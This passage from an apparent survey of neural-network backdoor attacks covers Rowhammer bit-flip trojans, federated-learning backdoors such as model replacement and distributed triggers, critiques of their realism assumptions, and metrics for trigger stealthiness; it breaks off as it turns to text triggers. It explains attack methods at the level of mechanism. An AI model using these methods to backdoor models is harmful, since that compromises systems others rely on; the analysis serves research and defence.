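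Later attacks therefore reduced the number of flips or spread them out. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reported the first backdoor planted with Rowhammer on actual hardware. Flipping 10 of the 2.2 million bits in a smaller network, ResNet-20, gave an ASR of 92% and kept clean accuracy above 89%.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips required to one with an attack called OneFlip. Computers store full-precision numbers as a sign, an exponent and a fraction, so changing one bit of the exponent can double a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The attacker then designs a trigger that sends a very large signal through that weight. The paper reports an average ASR of 99.6%, with clean accuracy falling by an average of 0.06%.

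Roy and colleagues retested both methods on three memory modules from different manufacturers and got worse results. Hammering a page flips other vulnerable bits along with the intended one. With OneFlip on ResNet-20, clean accuracy fell from about 90% to 77.7% on one module, with an ASR of 83.2%, and to 64.2% on another, with an ASR of 66.7%. The method of Tol and colleagues reached an ASR of 83% to 87% on ResNet-20 but only about 63% on a larger network.

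Their own attack, ROBBIN, first maps the bits that will flip on a particular module, then places the network's weights in memory so that the flips work together. It reached an ASR of about 90% on all three modules. Clean accuracy on ResNet-20 fell by about five percentage points, a much larger drop than most training-time attacks caused in Tajalli and colleagues' experiments.

Part of that success came from the trigger alone, an optimized patch covering about a tenth of the image. When Roy and colleagues kept the weights out of vulnerable memory, the ASR on one module fell from 90% to 49% for a full-precision network and from 95% to 62% for an 8-bit one. These lower figures match how often the patch fooled the unaltered network. The patch was partly working as a universal adversarial patch, and the bit flips added only 41 and 33 percentage points. Reports of memory attacks should therefore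 include the trigger's success rate on the clean network.

The hardware experiments show that flipping bits in memory is physically possible, but the attacker still needs a program running on the same machine as the network, knowledge of the network's weights and time to map the memory. Roy and colleagues have shared cloud servers in mind but ran their tests on a desktop computer. The backdoor also disappears when the victim reloads the network from disk. Li, Meng and colleagues point out that it survives if the attacker flips the bit near the end of training, because the victim then saves the altered weight as part of the finished network.

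## Testing realism in federated learning

A participant in federated learning has more power than someone who only contributes images, but less than a company that trains the whole network. Participants control everything about their own share of the training, but a server combines their updates with those of others, and they cannot choose which rounds they join. Published attack success rates depend heavily on what researchers assume about these two limits.

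### A training round

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of federated learning system. In a "cross-device" system, such as the one that trains word suggestions for Google's phone keyboard, the participants, called clients, are thousands to billions of devices. In a "cross-silo" system, the clients are at most about a hundred organizations, such as banks or hospitals.

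In a cross-device system, the server starts each round by picking a few clients at random and sending them the current joint model. After training, each client returns an update, the difference between its version and the model it received, and the server combines these. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write this step as

*G*′ = *G* + (*η* / *N*) · Σ (*L*ᵢ − *G*)

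where *G* is the current joint model, *G*′ the new one, *L*ᵢ the version trained by client *i*, *N* the total number of clients and *η* a step size set by the server. The sum covers only the *m* clients picked for the round. If *η* = *N*/*m*, the new model is the plain average of the returned versions, so with ten clients in a round each has a tenth of the influence. A smaller step size reduces this further. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, *N* was 100 and *η* was 1, so the server multiplied each update by a hundredth.

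### Poisoned data and altered updates

If a client poisons only its data, its update contains a backdoor, but averaging removes most of it, and updates from honest clients in later rounds gradually erase the rest. The attacker can compensate only by participating often or controlling many clients.

A client can avoid this dilution by altering its update. In model replacement, the attacker trains a backdoored version of the joint model and multiplies the update by about the factor the server will divide it by, which was 100 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. When the joint model has nearly finished learning, the honest updates roughly cancel each other out, so the new joint model is close to the attacker's version.

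Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested triggers that occur naturally, such as green cars, which the attacker wanted the model to label as birds. After one malicious update using model replacement, the model gave the attacker's label almost 100% of the time, though this rate then declined gradually. Poisoned data alone had no lasting effect in the same test. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

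The gap was larger for a next-word prediction model trained on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users. Eight compromised clients were enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Data poisoning would need at least 50 times as many clients. The paper puts the number at 400 in its introduction, but at 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,100, in its results.

These experiments favour the attacker in two ways. Only the attacker had pictures with the trigger, so no honest client trained the model to label green cars as cars. The success rate on CIFAR-10 was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three pictures, so it is weak evidence that green cars in general would trigger the backdoor.

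### Distributed triggers

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), short for "distributed backdoor attack", divides a trigger among several clients. In the image experiments, four attackers each train with a different piece of a pattern. The complete pattern later activates the backdoor, although it never appeared in any client's data.

Xie and colleagues compared splitting the trigger among the attackers with giving every attacker the whole pattern. In one test, each attacker submitted a single enlarged update. Fifty rounds later on MNIST, the distributed trigger still had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 21% for the undivided one. In another test, four of the ten clients in every round were attackers, who did not enlarge their updates. Xie and colleagues say they fixed participation to see the difference between the attacks quickly and to keep random selection from affecting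 it. This is a reasonable way to compare two triggers, but it gives little evidence of how often either would succeed in a deployed system.

Enlarged updates can also reveal the attack. At the largest multiplier Xie and colleagues tried, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell to 2.75% in the round of the attack, a drop that any server testing the joint model at that point would detect.

### Ten dimensions for comparing attacks

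*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 attacks on ten dimensions. Three dimensions concern the backdoor, three concern the assumptions about the attacker, and four concern efficiency. The table shows the paper's entries for four attacks. The edge-case attack mislabels inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have, such as photographs of one airline's planes. Neurotoxin alters only the weights that honest clients rarely change.

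| Dimension | Model replacement | DBA | Edge-case | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Natural or added trigger | Added trigger | Natural trigger | Not the main focus |
| Model poisoning | Enlarged update | Not the main focus | Not the main focus | Part of the weights |
| Access | White-box | White-box | Black-box | White-box |
| Needs several clients | No | Yes | No | No |
| Attacks over many rounds | No | No | Yes | Yes |
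| Joint model must be nearly trained | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Extended durability | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Considers stealthiness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type of federated learning | Horizontal | Horizontal | Horizontal | Horizontal |
| Applications | Images, text | Images | Images, text | Images, text |

"Horizontal" means that clients hold the same kind of data about different examples. The labels "black-box" and "white-box" here describe an attacker's abilities as much as their knowledge, which is unusual. A black-box attacker can replace only the local data, while a white-box attacker can also change the local training.

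The three assumptions about the attacker are the most useful part of the table for judging realism. Eight of the 16 attacks need several cooperating clients, and 12 must continue over many rounds. But a single "yes" or "no" can hide differences between experiments. The "no" for DBA under "many rounds" fits the test with enlarged updates, but not the test in which the attackers took part in every round. The "no" for durability is also surprising, given how long the distributed trigger lasted on MNIST.

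The table doesn't show how many clients the attacker controls or what share of each round's participants they make up. Nguyen and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the survey that malicious clients are often between 0.01% and 1% of the total. In their table, an attack that needs 20% of clients would look as realistic as one that succeeds with 0.01%.

### A retest under more practical conditions

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (March 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues retested six backdoor attacks in a common framework. They simulated 100 clients, with the server picking ten per round, and varied the share of compromised clients from 1% to 10%. The server averaged updates without any defence. This is plausible, since 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed list no protection against poisoning.

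The researchers tested the model replacement, DBA, edge-case, Neurotoxin, CerP and A3FL attacks. In CerP, several attackers coordinate their poisoned updates, and A3FL adapts its attack during training. The researchers used two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and the handwritten characters of FEMNIST), two text datasets (IMDB film reviews and AG News articles) and two tabular datasets (Purchase100 shopping records and Texas100 hospital records). They ran CerP and A3FL only on the image datasets.

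The experiments compared an "ideal" setting with a "practical" one. In the ideal setting, all clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, clients had different mixtures of classes, slower devices did less training, and some updates failed to arrive. The FEMNIST dataset kept its original division among clients in both settings.

Many papers report the ASR after the final round, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues averaged it over the last tenth of training:

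sustained ASR = (1 / *k*) · Σ ASRₜ

where *k* is the number of rounds in that last tenth and ASRₜ is the rate after round *t*. For CIFAR-10, *k* was about 200. They also measured how much the rate varied from round to round. If a backdoor worked perfectly in half of these rounds and failed in the others, its sustained ASR would be 50%, but a paper that reported only the final round could give 100% or 0%.

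In the ideal setting, several attacks came close to the maximum on many datasets. The practical setting produced much less uniform results:

| Data | Results in the practical setting |
|---|---|
| Texas100 | Edge-case stayed effective; DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much weaker at every compromised share |
| Purchase100 | DBA did well at one compromised share, but accuracy on normal inputs collapsed there; model replacement mostly failed |
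| CIFAR-10 | Several attacks still had a high sustained ASR, though some varied widely between rounds |
| IMDB, AG News | Several attacks still had a high sustained ASR |

Success rates also fluctuated widely on FEMNIST and both sets of records. A larger share of compromised clients did not always help the attacker, since some success rates rose and then fell as that share increased.

These results are good evidence that an attack's strength on one dataset may not carry over to another, but weaker evidence about the cause. Chen, Zhao and colleagues partly attribute the drop to random participation, but their two settings differ only in how varied the clients are. As they describe the attacks, the server picks compromised clients at random like any others, so the comparison cannot show how much an attacker loses by not taking part in every round.

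The poor results for model replacement are especially hard to interpret. The researchers argue that a practical attacker should not enlarge updates, and say their threat model excludes doing so. But model replacement depends on enlarging updates, and without this the attack is close to the data poisoning that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used as their weak baseline. The paper does not report the multipliers, triggers or local poisoning rates it used.

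Some of the practical conditions had been used before. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues picked ten of 100 clients at random and divided the images about as unevenly. The main additions for that dataset were differences in device speed and connection quality.

### How often the server picks an attacker

Chen, Zhao and colleagues illustrate the participation problem with two calculations. In the first, they work out how many of 100 clients an attacker must compromise to have a 99% chance that at least four of them are among the ten picked in a round, and get 71. This is correct if the server can pick the same client more than once in a round. A server normally picks ten different clients, which lowers the answer to 69. Either number supports their point, since nobody could plausibly compromise that many clients.

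The second calculation is more misleading. They state that an attack lasting five rounds has a 0.001% chance of happening, because 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. This is the chance that the server picks one particular client in five particular rounds. An attacker with ten compromised clients needs only one of them to appear each time. The chance of that in a single round is

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 0.67

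and 0.67⁵ is about 0.13, or 13%. That is more than 10,000 times their figure.

The next table extends the calculation to the shares used in their experiments.

| Compromised clients out of 100 | At least one in a given round | At least one in each of five given rounds | At least four in a given round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
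| 7 | 53% | 4.3% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | 0.8% |

An attacker can also wait until compromised clients happen to be selected for several rounds in a row. Over the 2,000 rounds of the CIFAR-10 experiments, a single compromised client would have roughly a 2% chance of appearing in five consecutive rounds at some point. With ten compromised clients, it is almost certain that at least one of them would appear in each of five consecutive rounds at some point.

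The last column shows how much Xie and colleagues' repeated test favoured the attackers. With ten compromised clients, four or more would appear together in about one round in 120, rather than in every round as in the test. Their test with enlarged updates is easier to reproduce under random selection, because each attacker has to appear only once. If the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, it would take about 20 rounds on average for four given clients to each be picked at least once. Intervals of one to 50 rounds between the attackers gave similar results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but long intervals weakened the attack on MNIST.

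A fixed schedule does not have to exaggerate an attack's effectiveness if it matches the average rate of random selection. If each round selects ten of 100 clients, a single compromised client takes part every ten rounds on average, so a test could have it attack every tenth round. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) defends fixed schedules for cases with at most one attacker per round, because they make results less variable and easier to compare. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) tested both approaches on handwritten characters and found that fixed schedules were only slightly more effective than random selection. A smaller share of compromised clients did weaken the backdoor, especially below 1%.

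### What production systems would allow

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, had already argued in 2021 that researchers assumed far too many compromised clients. Some attack papers allowed 25%, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. They consider 0.1% a practical upper limit for an attacker who poisons only data, and 0.01% for one who alters updates. The second limit is lower because altering updates requires breaking into each device's software, which poisoning data does not.

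They estimate that a phone bought for this purpose costs about $25. For the keyboard app, 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million before the cost of modifying them and avoiding detection. An attacker could instead take over other people's phones, but might then make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

By these standards, even Chen, Zhao and colleagues' practical setting favors the attacker. The attacker's smallest share, 1%, is 100 times the proposed limit for altered updates. In a simulation with 100 clients, 1% is a single client, so an attacker cannot control a smaller share.

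Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated up to 34,000 clients and found that poisoning did little damage when the share of malicious clients was realistic. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%. They attribute this to the random selection of clients, which leaves many rounds without any attacker. However, they tested only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, and they warn in an appendix against treating backdoors as equivalent. They note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even into a defended system, although it has no effect as a general attack on an undefended one.

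In their largest simulation, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. At the 0.01% limit, the attacker would control about three clients, and the server would pick one of them about twice during training. Two chances would achieve little for an attacker trying to lower overall accuracy, because honest updates would repair the damage, but one might be enough for model replacement. Similarly, in the Reddit experiment, the server would pick one of the eight compromised clients about once in 100 rounds if it picked 100 clients each round.

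### Which assumptions inflate the risk

Experiments that assume a large share of compromised clients exaggerate the threat that almost any attack poses to cross-device systems, because the attacker takes part in more training rounds and has more influence in each one. Results with 10% or 20% of clients compromised are therefore poor evidence of the threat to a phone keyboard's model.

Guaranteed participation greatly helps data poisoning and the repeated version of DBA, which need frequent contributions to offset the honest updates. It matters much less for model replacement, which can succeed in a single round. *Neurotoxin* (2022) is an intermediate case. Its experiments place exactly one compromised device in each round of the attack but limit the number of such rounds, and its method aims to make the backdoor last after they end. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) also tries to succeed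 with few contributions, by anticipating what other clients will submit.

Guaranteed participation is realistic in cross-silo systems, where every organization normally takes part in every round. It is harder to explain how an attacker would gain control of a bank or hospital, or why such an organization would risk its contract by cheating. For these reasons, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates impractical in this setting.

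Model replacement depends most on the assumption that the server will accept an unusually large update. The server cannot inspect individual updates if it uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only their sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected systems to use it, but five of the nine industry platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues surveyed do not. On those platforms, an update 100 times the usual size would be easy to spot if someone checked. The edge-case attack depends less on this assumption because it can work without enlarging its updates.

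Model replacement works best when the joint model is nearly trained, and a client cannot choose which round it joins. But many deployed systems keep training indefinitely, so a patient attacker will eventually be selected at a suitable time.

How long the backdoor must last depends on what the attacker wants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round, which could be enough for an attacker who needs to fool a model once and can tell when the backdoor is active. Chen, Zhao and colleagues average how well the backdoor works over the last tenth of training. An attacker who wants a keyboard to keep recommending a product would need to meet this standard.

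## Measuring traces in inputs, features and weights

How hard a backdoor is to notice depends on who is looking and what they can examine. A person checking a training set sees images and labels. A program that screens inputs checks each image as it reaches the network, and may also have access to the network's response. An auditor with the weights can inspect the network's internals but may have no poisoned images and may not know the trigger.

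Tajalli and colleagues measure the traces a backdoor attack leaves in three places: the image, the features (the activations inside the network, usually in the layer before the output) and the weights. An attack that leaves a small trace in one place can leave a large one in another. According to Xu and colleagues, triggers that are invisible in the image can stand out more in the features than visible ones such as the BadNets patch. They suspect this is because a faint trigger changes few pixels, so the network has to react more strongly to it.

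### Changes to the image

Input metrics compare an original image *x* with its triggered version *x*′. Each consists of *n* numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, the simplest metrics are:

- *ℓ*₁ = Σ |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ|, the total change
- *ℓ*₂ = √(Σ (*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²), which gives large changes more weight
- *ℓ*∞ = max |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ|, the largest single change
- MSE (mean squared error) = *ℓ*₂² / *n*
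- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE), in decibels

Lower values mean a smaller footprint for the first four measures. For PSNR, higher values do, and the value is infinite for identical images. For a single pair of images of known size, any one of *ℓ*₂, MSE and PSNR determines the other two, so a paper that reports all three provides no more evidence than a paper that reports one.

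These metrics compare the images position by position. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can therefore produce a large error, although few people would notice. SSIM (structural similarity) instead compares small windows of the two images by brightness, contrast and structure:

SSIM = (2*mm*′ + *c*₁)(2*k* + *c*₂) / [(*m*² + *m*′² + *c*₁)(*v* + *v*′ + *c*₂)]

Here *m* and *m*′ are the mean values in the window before and after the change, *v* and *v*′ are the variances, *k* is the covariance, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The final score is the average over all windows, which is 1 for identical images and falls as they diverge. Because a small patch affects few windows, the average can stay high even when the patch is obvious.

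LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a separate, pretrained network and compares the activations:

LPIPS = Σₗ meanₚ ‖*w*ₗ ⊙ (*f*′ₗₚ − *f*ₗₚ)‖²

where *f*ₗₚ and *f*′ₗₚ are the normalized activations at layer *l* and position *p*, *w*ₗ contains weights fitted to human judgements of similarity, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. Identical images score 0. The result depends on the reference network, so a change that this network barely responds to gets a low score even if a person would see it.

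### A small patch against a faint change everywhere

A 32 × 32 colour image contains 3,072 values. If a 3 × 3 patch trigger changes 27 of them by 0.5, its *ℓ*₁ norm is 27 × 0.5 = 13.5, its *ℓ*₂ norm is √(27 × 0.25) = 2.60, and its MSE is 6.75 / 3,072 = 0.0022, which gives a PSNR of 26.6 dB. The table compares this patch with a trigger that changes every value by 5/255 and one that changes a quarter of the pixels by 10/255. The last resembles a pattern that Liao and colleagues used, which alters one pixel in each small block of the image.

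| Change | *ℓ*₁ | *ℓ*₂ | *ℓ*∞ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 values by 0.5 | 13.5 | 2.60 | 0.5 | 26.6 dB |
| All 3,072 values by 5/255 | 60.2 | 1.09 | 0.0196 | 34.2 dB |
| 768 values by 10/255 | 30.1 | 1.09 | 0.0392 | 34.2 dB |

The patch distorts the image less than the change to every value when measured by *ℓ*₁, but more when measured by the other three metrics. An author could therefore call either trigger stealthier by choosing the metric. The last two rows have the same *ℓ*₂ and PSNR, although one trigger changes four times as many pixels as the other.

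The order also depends on the strength of the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues write that *ℓ*₁ and *ℓ*₂ can both favour small patches. In this example, *ℓ*₁ already favours the patch when the change to every value is 2/255, but *ℓ*₂ would favour it only if that change were 12/255 or more.

Image size also affects these measures. On an 80 × 80 image, the size Tajalli and colleagues used for Imagenette, the same patch has a PSNR of 34.5 dB, because the average now includes many more unchanged values. Changing every value by 5/255 still gives 34.2 dB, but its *ℓ*₂ rises to 2.72. The patch is now the smaller perturbation by *ℓ*₂ and PSNR too, although both triggers are the same as before. Such figures can only be meaningfully compared for images of the same size.

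### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet and four other triggers on 40 people. For each trigger, they mixed 25 photographs of traffic signs with triggered copies of them, explained how the attack works, and asked the participants which images were genuine.

| Trigger | Triggered images judged genuine | Genuine images judged triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% |
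| Wave pattern | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% |

WaNet fooled people far more often than the other attacks did. Participants still caught 61.4% of its images, while guessing would have caught half and wrongly flagged half of the genuine ones. Nguyen and Tran therefore go too far when they conclude that people cannot detect WaNet's images. Knowing what to look for probably helped the participants, since some giveaways were as slight as a round sign that was not quite round.

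Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran the largest study, *Hide and Seek*. They applied ten backdoor attacks and ten adversarial-example attacks to images from six datasets. Computer science students completed 1,526 questionnaires, each covering about 20 images or image pairs. One group saw each image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. A second group saw three clean images from the same dataset, then judged new images one at a time. The third group had nothing to compare the images with.

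| What the students could compare with | Altered images flagged, all attacks | WaNet images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 75.9% | 28.5% | 5.2% |
| Three other clean images | 62.2% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 32.6% | 23.7% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. Students without any reference correctly flagged altered images 6 percentage points more often than students with three clean examples, but their false alarm rate was 11 points higher, so they were more suspicious without being better at telling the images apart. Liu and colleagues nevertheless take the higher detection rate as evidence against the belief that people unfamiliar with a dataset are easier to fool. For WaNet, the gap between detections and false alarms was 23 points with the original alongside, 5 points with clean examples and 9 points with no reference,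 so students could hardly recognize its images without the original.

Visible patches were the easiest to spot, with average detection rates of about 90% in all three groups. Another attack recoloured the whole image with a photo filter. Students flagged it 98.6% of the time when they had the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time otherwise, because a filtered photograph looks like an ordinary one. The filter had the highest MSE of all the attacks, more than 12 times that of the BadNets patch.

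This helps explain why metrics predict human judgement better in some settings than in others. Liu and colleagues ranked the attacks by each metric and by how often students detected them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that the two rankings were identical.

| Metric | Original alongside | Three clean examples | Nothing to compare with |
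|---|---|---|---|
| *ℓ*₁ | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| *ℓ*₂ | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| *ℓ*∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

All these metrics require the original image, which someone checking a downloaded dataset usually does not have. The correlations were much stronger among attacks that add faint noise across the whole image, so PSNR or LPIPS is a reasonable way to compare two noise triggers but a poor way to compare noise with a patch or a filter.

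Small patches were harder to spot in large photographs, while most triggers stood out against plain backgrounds. Students without a reference also wrongly flagged 48.8% of clean images from a dataset of digits on coloured backgrounds, but under 5.5% of clean photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary pictures.

Even an obvious trigger may survive a manual check. The students with three clean examples took about 3.3 seconds per image, so one person would need about 46 hours to check CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If 150 of those images carried a patch, a person working at that group's average rates would flag about 134 of them along with about 6,200 clean images, so only one flagged image in 47 would be poisoned. However, the questionnaires tested only images, not labels, and in a dirty-label attack the false labels would give the checker a second clue.

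Other studies are smaller. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) is about networks that process recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Only one of its 25 participants (4%) found the least visible trigger. Recruitment can also ruin a study. Liu and colleagues first tried paid online workers, who said two images were different about half the time, whether the images were identical or completely unlike each other.

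Liu and colleagues conclude that a trigger is hard to see if it is very faint or covers very little of the image, and that combining the two would be difficult because the network might not learn such a trigger. In *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022) report a trigger that combines them, changing less than 1% of the pixels by a magnitude of 1. If that means one step on the 0–255 brightness scale, the PSNR is above 68 dB. A separate network chooses which pixels to change in each image.

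### Separation in the features

Feature metrics test whether the network represents triggered images differently from clean ones. The silhouette score treats the two as groups. For each image,

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other images in its own group and *b* is the average distance to the images in the other group. The score is the mean of *s*. It is close to 1 if the groups are far apart and close to 0 if they overlap, so a lower score means a smaller footprint.

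The sliced-Wasserstein distance measures how far one group would have to move to match the other. It first projects the features onto a direction, which reduces each image to a single number. For two groups of *N* images, it then sorts both lists of numbers and compares them in order:

*W*² = (1 / *N*) Σ (*u*ᵢ − *u*′ᵢ)²

where *u*ᵢ and *u*′ᵢ are the *i*-th smallest numbers in the clean and triggered lists. The final distance is the square root of the average of *W*² over many directions. It is zero if the groups match in every direction. The version that Tajalli and colleagues use, called DSWD, takes its directions from the trained classifier instead of choosing them at random, so it concentrates on differences that affect the predicted class.

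Suppose that along one direction the clean images lie at 0, 1 and 2 and the triggered ones at 10, 11 and 12. The silhouette score is 0.87 and the distance is 10. If the triggered images move to 20, 21 and 22, the distance doubles, but the silhouette score rises only to 0.93. Once two groups are well separated, the silhouette score therefore changes little as they move further apart. The distance, however, depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies the distance by 10 and leaves the silhouette score unchanged, so distances from different networks are hard to compare.

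The silhouette score can also mislead when the triggered images do not form one group. In WaNet's case, they split into clusters according to their original classes. Each cluster may lie close to the target class, but the distances between the clusters raise *a* and lower the score. Tajalli and colleagues propose a class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI) for such cases. For each original class it computes

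(spread of the clean target class + spread of the triggered images) / distance between their centres

and averages the results. The spread is the average distance from a group's centre. A higher CDBI means more overlap and a smaller footprint.

Tajalli and colleagues compute the silhouette score and CDBI after compressing the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items together but distorts distances. CDBI varied by 12% to 14% when they repeated the compression. On CIFAR-10, its ranking of attacks correlated only moderately (0.52) with the ranking from the uncompressed features. CDBI is therefore useful for comparing attacks under one fixed procedure but not for comparing figures across papers.

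Attackers can also train their attacks to score well on these metrics. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes an attack by Doan and others that adjusts the trigger to minimize both the classifier's error on the attacker's label and a sliced-Wasserstein distance between clean and triggered features. Because the attack minimizes this distance directly, a different feature metric would give better evidence of stealthiness.

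### Sensitive channels in the weights

Weight metrics look for parts of the network that carry the backdoor. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the idea that a small trigger can change the output only if some channels are unusually sensitive. The Lipschitz constant of a function *g* is the smallest *L* for which

‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x*′‖

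holds for all pairs of inputs. In other words, it is the most that *g* can magnify a change. The exact constant for a channel is hard to compute, so they use an upper bound (UCLC). For channel *k* in layer *l*,

UCLC = ‖*w*ₖ‖ × *σ*(*W*₁) × … × *σ*(*W*ₗ₋₁)

where *w*ₖ contains the channel's own weights and *σ*(*W*ᵢ) is the most that layer *i* can stretch its input. The product of the *σ* terms is the same for every channel in a layer, so within a layer only the channel's own weights matter. For convolutional layers, Zheng and colleagues replace the exact stretch with a cheaper approximation.

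The second metric, trigger-activated change (TAC), measures how a channel responds to the actual trigger:

TAC = average over test images of ‖*F*ₖ(*x*) − *F*ₖ(*x*′)‖

where *F*ₖ(*x*) is the channel's output for image *x*. For both metrics, lower values mean a smaller footprint. In a BadNets network trained on CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues found that most of the channels with an extreme TAC also had an abnormally high UCLC. This is useful because an auditor can compute UCLC from the weights alone, whereas TAC requires the trigger.

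But a channel can have a high UCLC for reasons unrelated to any backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 network scored 6.09, not far below the 6.59 of a BadNets network, so the relevant comparison is with a clean network, not zero. *BAN* (2024) adds that Zheng and colleagues say little about how the channels' constants relate to the whole network's, and that estimates of Lipschitz constants tend to be too high.

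TAC has a different problem. A strong trigger changes the activations of a clean network too, so a high TAC may reflect a large change to the image. Tajalli and colleagues correct for this with a combined metric, the TAC–UCLC product (TUP):

TUP = (TAC in the backdoored network / TAC in a clean network) × UCLC

A channel has a high TUP only if it reacts to the trigger much more than it would in a clean network and can also greatly magnify changes. However, TUP was calculated only in the last convolutional layer and averaged over the channels, which can hide a backdoor that uses a single channel. In a layer of 512 channels, one channel with a TUP of 1,000 among others with a TUP of 2 would raise the average only to about 4.

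These metrics also vary between training runs. Tajalli and colleagues trained four of the attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. UCLC and TAC typically varied by about 17%, and the attacks' order by UCLC in one run did not predict their order in another. TUP varied by 7%, and the attacks' order by TUP was the same in every run. A difference of a few per cent in UCLC between two single networks is therefore very weak evidence of a difference between the attacks.

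The next table shows what someone needs to calculate each metric. All except UCLC require knowledge a defender would normally lack, so they are tools for researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

| Metric | Smaller footprint | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| *ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂, *ℓ*∞, MSE | Lower | Clean images and the trigger |
| PSNR, SSIM | Higher | Clean images and the trigger |
| LPIPS | Lower | Clean images, the trigger and a reference network |
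| Silhouette score | Lower | Clean images, the poisoned training images and the network's activations |
| CDBI | Higher | Clean images, the poisoned training images and the network's activations |
| DSWD | Lower | Clean images, the trigger, activations and weights |
| UCLC | Lower | Weights |
| TAC | Lower | Clean images, the trigger and activations |
| TUP | Lower | Clean images, the trigger, activations, weights and a clean network |

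### Triggers in training and in use

Some attacks, such as Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend and Narcissus, have two triggers to measure. Narcissus changes each value by up to 16/255 in the poisoned training images, but by up to 48/255 in the images that later activate the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the larger change lowers the PSNR from 24.2 to 14.9 dB.

The two measurements concern different observers, because someone checking a dataset sees only the training version, while a program that screens inputs after deployment receives only the later one. An attack that poisons no data, such as DFBA, has no training version, so a dataset check cannot expose it. Saha and others' hidden trigger attack is the extreme case, because its trigger is visible only in use. Liu and colleagues measured only that attack's training images, so their results do not show how conspicuous it is in use.

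The same distinction affects the feature metrics. Tajalli and colleagues calculate the silhouette score from poisoned training images and DSWD from triggered test images. When the two metrics disagree about Narcissus or Adap-Patch, the difference in trigger strength between the two sets of images could be part of the reason.

### Why a failed backdoor looks quiet

If a network has not learned the trigger, it processes a triggered image much like the original, so the features barely change and no channel has to respond strongly. A failed attack can therefore get excellent scores on feature and weight metrics. For example, BppAttack on Tiny-ImageNet had a DSWD of 1.36 when it worked and 0.049 when it failed. Input metrics do not have this problem, because the trigger changes the pixels whether or not the network responds.

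Partial failure has the same effect, but milder. In the five WaNet runs that differed only in random seed, ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with the weakest backdoors, and between 8.9 and 9.6 in the others. A researcher who published one of the weaker runs could claim a smaller footprint for the same attack. Footprints are comparable only between attacks with similar success rates, so a paper should report the ASR of the exact network it measured.

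### Judging triggers in text

Text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel, because replacing even one word is visible. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes triggers that range from rare strings such as "cf" to synonyms, whole sentences and particular grammatical structures. Researchers judge these triggers by whether the text still reads naturally and keeps its meaning.

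The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, often calculated with the language model GPT-2:

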